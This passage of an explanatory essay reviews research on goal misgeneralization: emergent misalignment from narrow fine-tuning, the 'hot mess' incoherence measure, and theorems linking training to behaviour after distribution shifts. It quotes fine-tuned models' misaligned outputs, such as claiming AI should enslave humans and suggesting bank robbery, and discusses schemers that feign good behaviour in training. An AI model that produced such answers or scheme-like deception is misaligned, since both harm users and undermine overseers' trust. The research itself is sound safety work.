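A researcher can also accept goal misgeneralization and still think catastrophe unlikely. Rohin Shah, the lead author of one of the main papers on the subject, now heads safety and alignment work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. Wiblin summarizes Shah's position as "plausible but unlikely". Shah had watched an agent follow a misleading partner from one penalty to the next, so his doubt can't come from a belief that networks produce only noise outside their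 training data.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A survey could separate these explanations by asking about a particular case before asking about risk in general, since people with different reasons for doubt should make different predictions. Researchers would read about the delivery robot and estimate how likely it is to reach the desk, go to the far wall or do nothing useful, first in a building like those it trained in and then in one where the desk is halfway along.

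| Reason for doubt | Expected answer for the halfway desk | Information that should weaken the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only noise out of distribution | The robot does nothing useful | CoinRun agents kept running past the coin to the same place |
| Trust in testing | It may go to the wall, but testers will find out first | Every test building had its desk at the end |
| Trust in engineering | It may go to the wall, and engineers will then retrain it | The first failure does damage that nobody can undo |
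| Models have no goals | It repeats habits from training, here and in familiar buildings | It reaches the same wall by new routes around new obstacles |

The survey could then show each person one randomly chosen item from the last column and ask again. An earlier study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, had researchers rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from various readings, which suggests that some would take part. The survey would need more people than Field had. If an item lowers the share of doubters from 50% to 35%, an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level requires about 170 people in each group. With four items and a comparison group that sees none of them, the survey would need 850 people, or about 8,500 invitations at Field's response rate.

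Gates's transcripts would be an easier place to start. Readers who did not know the purpose of the exercise could mark every remark about generalization in the 83 shared transcripts and note what conclusion the speaker drew from it. That would show how often researchers argue that a system given unfamiliar inputs would lack goals, but not where they got the idea. To test whether it comes from learning theory, a study could ask students the robot question before and after a course on the subject, and ask similar students before and after a different course. If the i.i.d. explanation is right, the first group should expect more noise after the course than before, and the second group should not.

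## 2023 to 2026: consistent and inconsistent failures in language models

Language models go through several kinds of training, unlike the game-playing agents, which went through one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In later rounds, called fine-tuning, its developers train it on smaller sets of examples to make it a useful assistant, and a customer may train it again on a narrow task. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on one narrow task could change how a model answered unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

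### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported that training on the full set left the model strongly misaligned, while training on only 500 different examples changed it little. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, The Decoder reported, and the original GPT-4o never did. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included the view that AI should enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

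Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes showed none either. Its training answers were the same as in the original experiment, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The misalignment apparently depended on the situation the examples implied, in which an assistant gives insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

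No answer about philosophy affected the loss during this fine-tuning. If the training had merely damaged the model's behaviour elsewhere, one would expect confused text. To check for this, researchers have another language model give each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence (whether it makes sense as a reply). An answer usually counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

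*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in four open-weight models tuned on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, and between 4% and 18% were incoherent. In all 12 combinations of model and field, answers that were coherent but harmful outnumbered incoherent ones. Tuning on good advice in the same fields produced at most 0.4% misaligned answers.

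### Other data and possible mechanisms

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

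Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a reward is a single number, it gives the model no hostile text to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that training strengthened something the model already represented. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, they found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

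Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in their open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written by a language model from the same material did. The form of the training data therefore matters as well as its subject.

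Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. The −0.73 average probably overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. But the trend appeared across many layers.

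This trend is hard to reconcile with the view that models behave randomly on unfamiliar inputs. Far from the fine-tuning data, the models' answers stayed mostly harmless, as they had been before fine-tuning, rather than becoming erratic.

Other results make a single evil character look less likely. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content, misalignment fell by about half on average. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues describe the cause of the effect as still contested.

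Some reported properties have also turned out to be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with bad financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, bad advice misaligned the model again.

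Most of these experiments score single answers, which can't show whether a model would keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles, any more than a classifier's labels can. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can produce organized changes in behavior outside the training task, but much weaker evidence that those changes amount to a goal.

### Outside which distribution?

A doubter could also object that these questions fall within the model's training distribution. Although the coding exercises don't mention ruling the world, plenty of text on the internet does, much of it in the voices of fictional villains. On this view, the fine-tuned model is imitating text it has already seen.

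The objection shows that "out of distribution" is ambiguous for a language model unless one says which distribution is meant. A prompt can have almost no probability in the fine-tuning data and still be ordinary in the pretraining data. Domingues and colleagues explicitly use the fine-tuning data as their reference. They sort test prompts and fine-tuning datasets into 15 subject areas and discard any prompt from the same area as the dataset. For example, they don't count a request for malware when they test a model tuned on insecure code. They don't try to exclude prompts that are ordinary in the pretraining data.

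Emergent misalignment contradicts the idea that fine-tuning on one distribution has only random effects on others. It provides little evidence about behavior outside the pretraining distribution, and a model might still produce random output when a prompt resembles nothing in either dataset. The CoinRun levels had a similar limitation, since they rearranged familiar parts.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeats the original fine-tuning and takes the objection further. It proposes that training on insecure code merely breaks the controls that developers placed on the underlying text predictor, which then returns to its default behaviour. Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They tested a GPT-4o variant that never had safety training. It gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas but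 was not broadly misaligned until they fine-tuned it on incorrect answers, so a lack of safety training is not enough to produce the effect. However, the variant had still learned to act as an assistant, and the fine-tuning might have broken that learned behaviour instead.

### The hot mess hypothesis

A fine-tuned model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time gives other answers 80% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were. Across such additions, the average harmfulness score for a question varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. (The changes were not entirely random, since a measure fitted to the original model's internal activity predicted them with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.)

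Two years before emergent misalignment was reported, the sensitivity of language models to such details had led Sohl-Dickstein to hypothesize that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If it is right, a very capable AI would be more likely to undermine its own efforts than to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

He tested the idea by surveying people. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: animals and other organisms, well-known humans, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

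Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several problems with it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. A clever animal's actions may also look incoherent only because we don't understand them. A less coherent agent can still be more effective, so he suggested multiplying an agent's total capability by the fraction of it that works towards one end. An agent with capability 10 and a fraction of 0.5 would score 5, while one with capability 100 and a fraction of 0.2 would score 20.

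### Measuring inconsistency

The 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues, which includes Sohl-Dickstein among its authors, replaced these judgments with a measurement. Give a model the same question many times. Its average answer may be wrong, which contributes bias, and its individual answers may differ from that average, which contributes variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

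error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The correct answer is the vector y = (1, 0, 0, 0), each of the model's answers is a vector f of the same form, and f̄ is the average of those answers. In the version based on the Brier score, which adds up squared differences, bias² is ‖y − f̄‖² and variance is the average of ‖f − f̄‖². If the model answers A 12 times and B 18 times in 30 attempts, then f̄ = (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.

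| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 30 times | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.97 |

The models in the middle two rows are wrong equally often, but the one that keeps choosing B scores lower. Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version of this score based on logarithms of probabilities, and find the same overall patterns with other versions.

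Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model many times. Here the model stays fixed, and only the examples in its prompt and the random choices in its output vary. The ten delivery robots, six of which went to the desk and four to the far wall, show a lot of variance as a group. But if the engineer tests one of those four alone and it goes to the wall every time, all its error is bias.

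### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result is that, on every type of task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each GPQA question and each software problem into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Long reasoning might still be a sign that the model is unsure, rather than the cause of its varying answers. When the researchers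 allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed.

| Models and task | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Level or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Higher |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | No upward trend |
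| Small networks trained to imitate an optimizer | Higher |

Hägele and colleagues trained networks to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. But the networks always chose the most probable next digit, so each starting point led to one fixed path. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, not from randomness.

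Error-incoherence also depends on how people use a model. Averaging several answers leaves bias unchanged and divides variance by the number of answers. For the model in the third row of the multiple-choice table, averaging 12 answers cuts the variance from 0.72 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.11, so most of the remaining error is systematic even though the model hasn't changed.

None of these tests compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. A hard science question may closely resemble the training data, so inconsistent answers to it don't show that models produce noise out of distribution. Stronger models have also replaced the 2025 models tested, and the mixed results for model size give little basis for predicting how the errors of late-2026 models divide between bias and variance. Measuring that would require similar repeated attempts with the newer models.

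### Criticism and revision

In February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost exactly 1, although it is rarely wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0.

If there are only two possible outcomes and a model gives the wrong one with probability p, bias² is 2p² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. A delivery robot that goes to the far wall on one day in ten scores 0.9, whether it finds its way there around every obstacle or drifts there by accident.

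With two possible outcomes, more frequent mistakes lower the score the formula gives. This suggests that the result for task length was not obvious, although one commenter on the critique thought it was, reasoning that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. The result therefore gives some information about how mistakes are distributed, but not about what purpose they serve.

A respondent for the paper accepted part of the criticism and proposed the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency", distinguishing this from consistency within a single run, which the study had not measured. A robot that drives expertly to the desk on some days and to the far wall on others is consistent within each run but not across runs. Another commenter doubted that such a system would be stable, since one that forgot its goal overnight might also forget it halfway down the corridor. This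 doubt is reasonable for a long project, but less so for a task short enough that a model can still access its earlier steps. A third commenter pointed out that varying one's actions can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

Hägele and colleagues revised the paper to use the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, call the result for long tasks the most robust, and add that their method requires a well-defined correct answer. That requirement makes hidden or open-ended goals hard to study. In the paper's abstract, they still predict that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The data support the more limited conclusion that these models' errors on long tasks varied a lot between attempts.

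### Two arguments from counting

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues observe that systems which optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. A straight line likewise has measure zero in a plane, because a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect an AI to act as an optimizer without considerable effort to make it one.

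*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers that systems which write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training does not pick systems at random. The argument is also about exact optimizers, but a system only has to be close to one to be dangerous. Such systems do not have measure zero, just as the strip of points within a centimetre of a line has an area. In the "Hot Mess" paper's own experiment, small networks came close enough to an optimizer for their error to fall steadily as they grew.

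In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out another counting argument, this one about schemers, which are models that behave well in training because doing so will help them pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, only a few goals lead a model to behave well for its own sake, but almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well. Schemers therefore outnumber honest models among those that do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in 2024, pointing out that the same kind of count, applied to all the functions that fit the training data, would imply that neural networks never generalize.

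The two arguments count different things. The measure-zero remark considers all systems, before training has selected any of them. The scheming argument considers only models that already have goals and already do well in training. But a count gives a probability only when combined with a weight for each function, just as the no-free-lunch theorem gives an average only when combined with a weight for each possible truth. If w(f) is the chance that training would arrive at function f before one takes the training data into account, then

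P(scheming | fits the data) = (sum of w(f) over schemers that fit) / (sum of w(f) over all functions that fit).

Suppose one honest function and 999 scheming ones fit the data. With equal weights, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. Now suppose training favours short descriptions, so that a function that takes b bits to describe has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. If the honest function takes 10 bits and each schemer takes 25, the chance of a schemer is about 3%. If each schemer takes only 15 bits, the chance is about 97%. The number of schemers is the same in all three cases. The measure-zero remark also needs a weighting, because a training process that favoured optimizers could make them common even if they occupied very little of the space of all systems.

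## 2024 to 2026: theorems that link behaviour in training to behaviour elsewhere

Several theorems published since 2024 assume something about the agent, for instance that it copes with many distribution shifts, and show what else must be true of it. They do not rely on counting the functions that fit the training data.

### Agents that cope with many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a wide range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. Invariance theory had already connected causes with predictions that stay accurate after a shift, but its results did not cover an agent's choices.

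An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every distribution shift in a sufficiently large set. Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows the agent's utility function can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility, using only the agent's choices under those shifts. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and they disappear when δ is 0.

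The proof uses the probability at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose the delivery robot can take the stairs, which always earn 0.6, or the lift, which earns 1 if it works and 0 if it is out of order. Let p be the chance that the lift works during rush hour. An observer tells the robot that with probability r it will face an ordinary rush hour, and that otherwise somebody will have switched the lift off. The lift's expected reward is then r·p, so an optimal robot takes the lift only when r·p is above 0.6. If the robot switches from stairs to lift as r rises past 0.75, p must be 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. If the same test for quiet hours gives 0.95, the lift is less likely to work during rush hour.

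A robot with a regret of up to 0.03 could switch anywhere between r = 0.71 and r = 0.79, and the observer's estimate of p would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains why the argument also applies to indirect causes of the utility. To control the utility under every disturbance, an agent must account for the utility's direct causes, then for their causes, and so on up the chain.

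The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local intervention on every environment variable, and with every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing its value or moving an object by a set distance.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent would have nothing to learn.
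- The agent's decision does not change any environment variable that affects the utility. This covers classifying an X-ray but excludes most reinforcement learning.
- The probabilities in the environment do not cancel out exactly. Such coincidences are possible but have measure zero.

The result allows the agent to be told which shift has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so the result also covers agents that cope without being told. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) addressed the restriction on decisions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, where they proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, as the delivery robot's do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows, however, that a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of each action, can be optimal without having learned how its actions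 change the state of the world.

The theorem also implies that if the training data cannot reveal the causal model, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. For example, a huge i.i.d. sample of diseases and symptoms shows how often they occur together, but without further assumptions it doesn't show which causes which. Richens and Everitt call this "a hidden causal discovery problem". A similar guarantee is missing from domain adaptation theory, though the argument there is different.

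Some networks seem to learn models that work outside their training data. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board lay outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network's predictions outside that distribution were not pure noise, though a network can predict legal moves without having a goal of winning.

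### What the theorem leaves open about goals

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, so it cannot be used to predict whether the delivery robot will succeed when the desk moves. A robot that circles beside the lifts has high regret, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also doesn't favour the intended goal, since it holds for almost any utility function, including one that rewards reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Richens and Everitt count changing an object's position as a local intervention, so moving the coin is one of the shifts an agent must handle to meet the theorem's condition. The CoinRun agent fails that condition if it is judged by whether it gets the coin. If it is judged by whether it reaches the end of the level, it handled this shift, but the condition requires it to handle all the others too.

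The observer must also know the goal to infer anything about the model from the choices. In the lift example, the observer calculated the probability from the switching point and the stairs' reward of 0.6. If the robot in fact valued the stairs at 0.5, the same switch at r = 0.75 would mean that p is 0.67, so a different goal combined with a different belief would produce the same choice.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy, without further data, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. A robot that can deliver parcels under all these shifts has therefore learned enough to carry them to the far wall just as reliably. This supports the part of the risk argument that says skills can serve more than one goal, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce the wrong goal.

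### Two models behind the same behaviour

A year later, Richens and Everitt, with Alexis Bellot, asked the reverse question in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). The paper considers an AI system that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model. An observer has a complete record of what the system does in training and what happens as a result, and tries to predict its choices after a shift.

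They call the AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every possible decision there. Grounding in the training environment doesn't require the model to be right about any other. The AI is weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision is not the best one in any model consistent with the record. To check this, the observer uses the preference gap between two decisions:

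Δ(a over b) = expected utility of a after the shift − expected utility of b after the shift,

with both expectations taken from the AI's own model. If the smallest gap that any consistent model allows is above 0, the AI will not choose b.

In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients are of five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type.

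| Type | Blood pressure in training | Result of A | Result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Poor | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Poor | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Good | Well | Well |
| 5 | Poor | Ill | Ill |

Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly but differ on these patients.

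| Situation | Well after A | Well after B | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for them, so A will still cure half of them (20% of all patients) and B will still cure them all (40%). For the other 60%, nobody has seen how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good. The gap of B over A is smallest if A cures all of that 60% and B cures none, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap of A over B is smallest if B cures all of them and A cures none, which gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment.

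The result would be different if good blood pressure had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had it, and among them A cured half and B cured all. B would then cure at least 90% of the patients who take the second drug, and A would cure at most 55% (45% plus the remaining 10%). The observer could rule out A without knowing which model the AI uses.

This example separates claim 2, that the training data do not determine behaviour, from claim 3, that the behaviour is random. The example assumes that the AI is a perfect optimizer. Under model 1 it prescribes B to every patient on the second drug, and under model 2 it prescribes A to all of them. The observer can't tell which will happen, however long the record is, but the AI's decision isn't random. Because the example assumes perfect optimization, it can't show that trained networks behave like this AI.

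Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which makes the AI still harder to predict.

| What the observer assumes | Smallest gap, B over A | Smallest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The model is exactly right about training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's probabilities are slightly wrong (total variation up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has a proxy goal that agrees with at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
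| Something has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The third row matters most for the dispute about goals. In that row, the AI pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded one, and the two mostly agree in training. The bounds cover every way the two could be related after the shift, so the observer doesn't need to know which is true.

The bounds are useless for the delivery robot. No training building has a halfway desk, so the training record rules nothing out, and the smallest gap is −1 in both directions even if the robot's model is exactly right about training. A robot that drives to the far wall might want the parcel on the desk but wrongly expect the reward at the end of the corridor, or its goal might be the end of the corridor. Either way, it would behave the same in training. Data from more environments can tighten the bounds.

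### Sampling requirements instead of examples

In October 2026 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, proposed to extend learning theory itself to the problem of unintended goals. Ordinary PAC learning deals with one loss and one distribution. Their version, Aligned-PAC learning, has a whole collection of requirements, each consisting of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A further distribution, T, generates the requirements. The learner sees some of them and should satisfy the rest too. Its objective is to minimize the probability of violating a requirement drawn from T:

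P[E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ],

where the expectation is over situations x from D.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A model can lower its average loss by predicting more precisely where people drive on a wide, empty road, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate requirements, it gains nothing from improving on a road where it already meets the threshold, and that improvement can't make up for hitting something. The engineer can also give hazards a large share of T, even if they are rare in traffic.

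Most of the theorems are about checking a finished system. Theorem 1 uses a smoother measure than the objective above. If a system's average loss on a requirement is over the threshold, the measure is the square of the excess, and otherwise it is 0. The misalignment gap is the average of this measure over T minus its average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

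N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each,

rounding both up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The engineer makes as many draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and tests each on 10 new examples, for a total of 70,120 examples. Each of the two averages can be off by 0.025 because of which requirements came up, and by another 0.025 because ten examples give only a rough idea of the average loss. Together these errors make up the permitted 0.1.

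An accuracy of 0.1 is coarser than it sounds, because the measure is a square. A system could satisfy its training requirements and exceed almost every other threshold by 0.3, and the gap would still be only 0.09. Asking for ε = 0.01 raises the number of fresh requirements to 350,563, with 100 examples each. (A cleverer estimator needs a total number of examples that grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove is the best possible apart from a constant factor.)

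A pass-or-fail certificate needs less testing and is closer to the original objective. The engineer draws 60 requirements, tests 35 examples of each, and accepts the system only if its average loss on each requirement is within the threshold. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of the requirements in T has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good system may fail by chance, but for a safety test that is better than passing a bad one.

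The result on training is weaker. It assumes that a single rule satisfies almost every requirement by some margin, and that for any weighting of the training requirements, the learning method can find a rule whose weighted average loss is nearly the lowest possible. The procedure trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that model handles badly, trains another, and repeats. It keeps all the models and picks one at random for each task. With high probability, this random choice satisfies every training requirement on average, though individual models may not. For 100 requirements, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of 0.1 after subtracting the learning method's error, the theorem requires 24,355 rounds, each with a call to the learning method. The theorem covers only the requirements used in training, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on them extends to unseen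 ones.

The i.i.d. assumption still applies, but to requirements rather than examples, since the fresh requirements in a test must be independent draws from T. Suppose each requirement is that the robot fail in at most 5% of buildings of a certain kind. If nobody has thought of moving the desk, every requirement in T describes buildings with the desk at the end of the corridor. The robot that has learned to go to the end of the corridor satisfies them all, so it has a gap of 0 and passes the certificate.

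If 2% of the requirements involve a moved desk, this robot still has a 30% chance of getting through 60 requirements without encountering a moved desk. If the engineer raises the share to 30%, that chance falls below one in a billion. So once somebody has thought of the situation that reveals the wrong goal, the framework can expose it much more efficiently than waiting for such buildings to turn up in a random sample. But Shah and colleagues had already identified the hard part as anticipating which features matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, and warn that it might share blind spots with the system it is testing.

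Another theory of alignment from 2026 uses the i.i.d. assumption in the usual way. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that generates several answers to a prompt and learns to pick a good one. If each answer has at least a 20% chance of being good, 15 answers are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is good. The paper characterizes exactly when a system can learn to pick a good answer for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.

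### Generalization without a distribution

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, start without any distribution. They compare two finite sets of data, one used for training and one met later, and look for bounds of the form

loss on the later data ≤ loss on the training data + dissimilarity of the two sets.

The bounds hold for any two sets that meet the theorem's conditions, wherever the data came from. Probability is needed only to argue that the dissimilarity is likely to be small.

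One of their bounds is easy to calculate for the delivery robot. Suppose a program predicts the reward as w₁a + w₂b, where a is 1 if the parcel is at the desk, b is 1 if it is at the end of the corridor, and each is otherwise 0. In training, every delivered parcel has a = b = 1 and earns a reward of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit. The learning method in the theorem picks the fitting weights with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which are ½ and ½. In a building where the desk is halfway along the corridor, the program predicts a reward of ½ both at the desk, where the reward is 1, and at the end of the corridor, where it is 0, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

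The bound is D²·(s_all − s_train), where s_train is the squared size of the learned weights, ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The smallest weights that fit the old and new data together are 1 and 0, and s_all is their squared size, 1. D² measures how much predictions on the new data can vary without changing those on the training data. It is the largest mean squared prediction on the new data from any weights with a squared size of 1 that predict 0 for every training parcel, which here is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.5·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which equals the program's error.

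So it is possible to bound the error on data unlike any in training without assuming anything about how the data arose. But the bound depends on s_all, which in turn depends on the correct rewards in the new buildings. When those rewards are unknown, the value of s_all has to be assumed, like λ in the domain adaptation bound. A preference for small weights also completely determines the program's predictions in the new building, but those predictions don't favour the desk over the wall.

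Another of their results shows where the i.i.d. assumption is needed. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Raginsky and Recht consider n examples that it can separate, leaving each one out in turn, training on the others, and testing on the one left out. They prove that the average loss on the left-out examples is at most R²‖f‖²/n, where R is the size of the largest input and ‖f‖ is the size of the classifier trained on all n examples. With R = 1, ‖f‖² = 25 and n = 1,000, the method misclassifies at most 25 of the left-out examples. This holds for any 1,000 separable examples with these values, including ones that an adversary chose.

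Any conclusion about the next example depends on assuming that it resembles the ones left out. If all the examples are i.i.d. and a classifier with ‖f‖² of at most 25 always separates them, the chance of an error on the next one is at most 2.5%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the same bound in a 1974 book, but they assumed i.i.d. data from the beginning, which made it hard to see how little of the argument needs that assumption. Raginsky and Recht say that some other guarantees, including PAC-Bayes bounds, have no such simple deterministic version.

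They also object to how people use the term "out-of-distribution". People use it to explain a model's failure on new data, but it also makes success on new data look like a special ability to transfer. Nobody has checked a distribution in either case, because nobody can observe one. The objection applies to doubters who predict noise "out of distribution" and to anyone who predicts a coherent goal there. Both would do better to name the difference between the old and the new data, such as the position of the desk.

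Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist. They consider a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Suppose that, among millions of people, only three have a particular combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them happen to default. If the true distribution is the record of the whole population, the true probability of default for such people is 2/3. A sensible bank would want to learn a pattern that works well on average, not this number, which could change greatly with one more borrower or if the record covered 20 years instead of 10.

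Höltgen and Williamson give a version of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis theorem that doesn't assume an underlying distribution, which answers a possible objection that stable patterns are themselves evidence of one. In their version, a fixed collection of examples is split into l examples for training and at least as many for later. The theorem bounds the share of all possible splits in which some rule's error rates on the two parts differ by more than ε. For threshold rules, with l = 10,000 and ε = 0.08, that share is at most about 2%.

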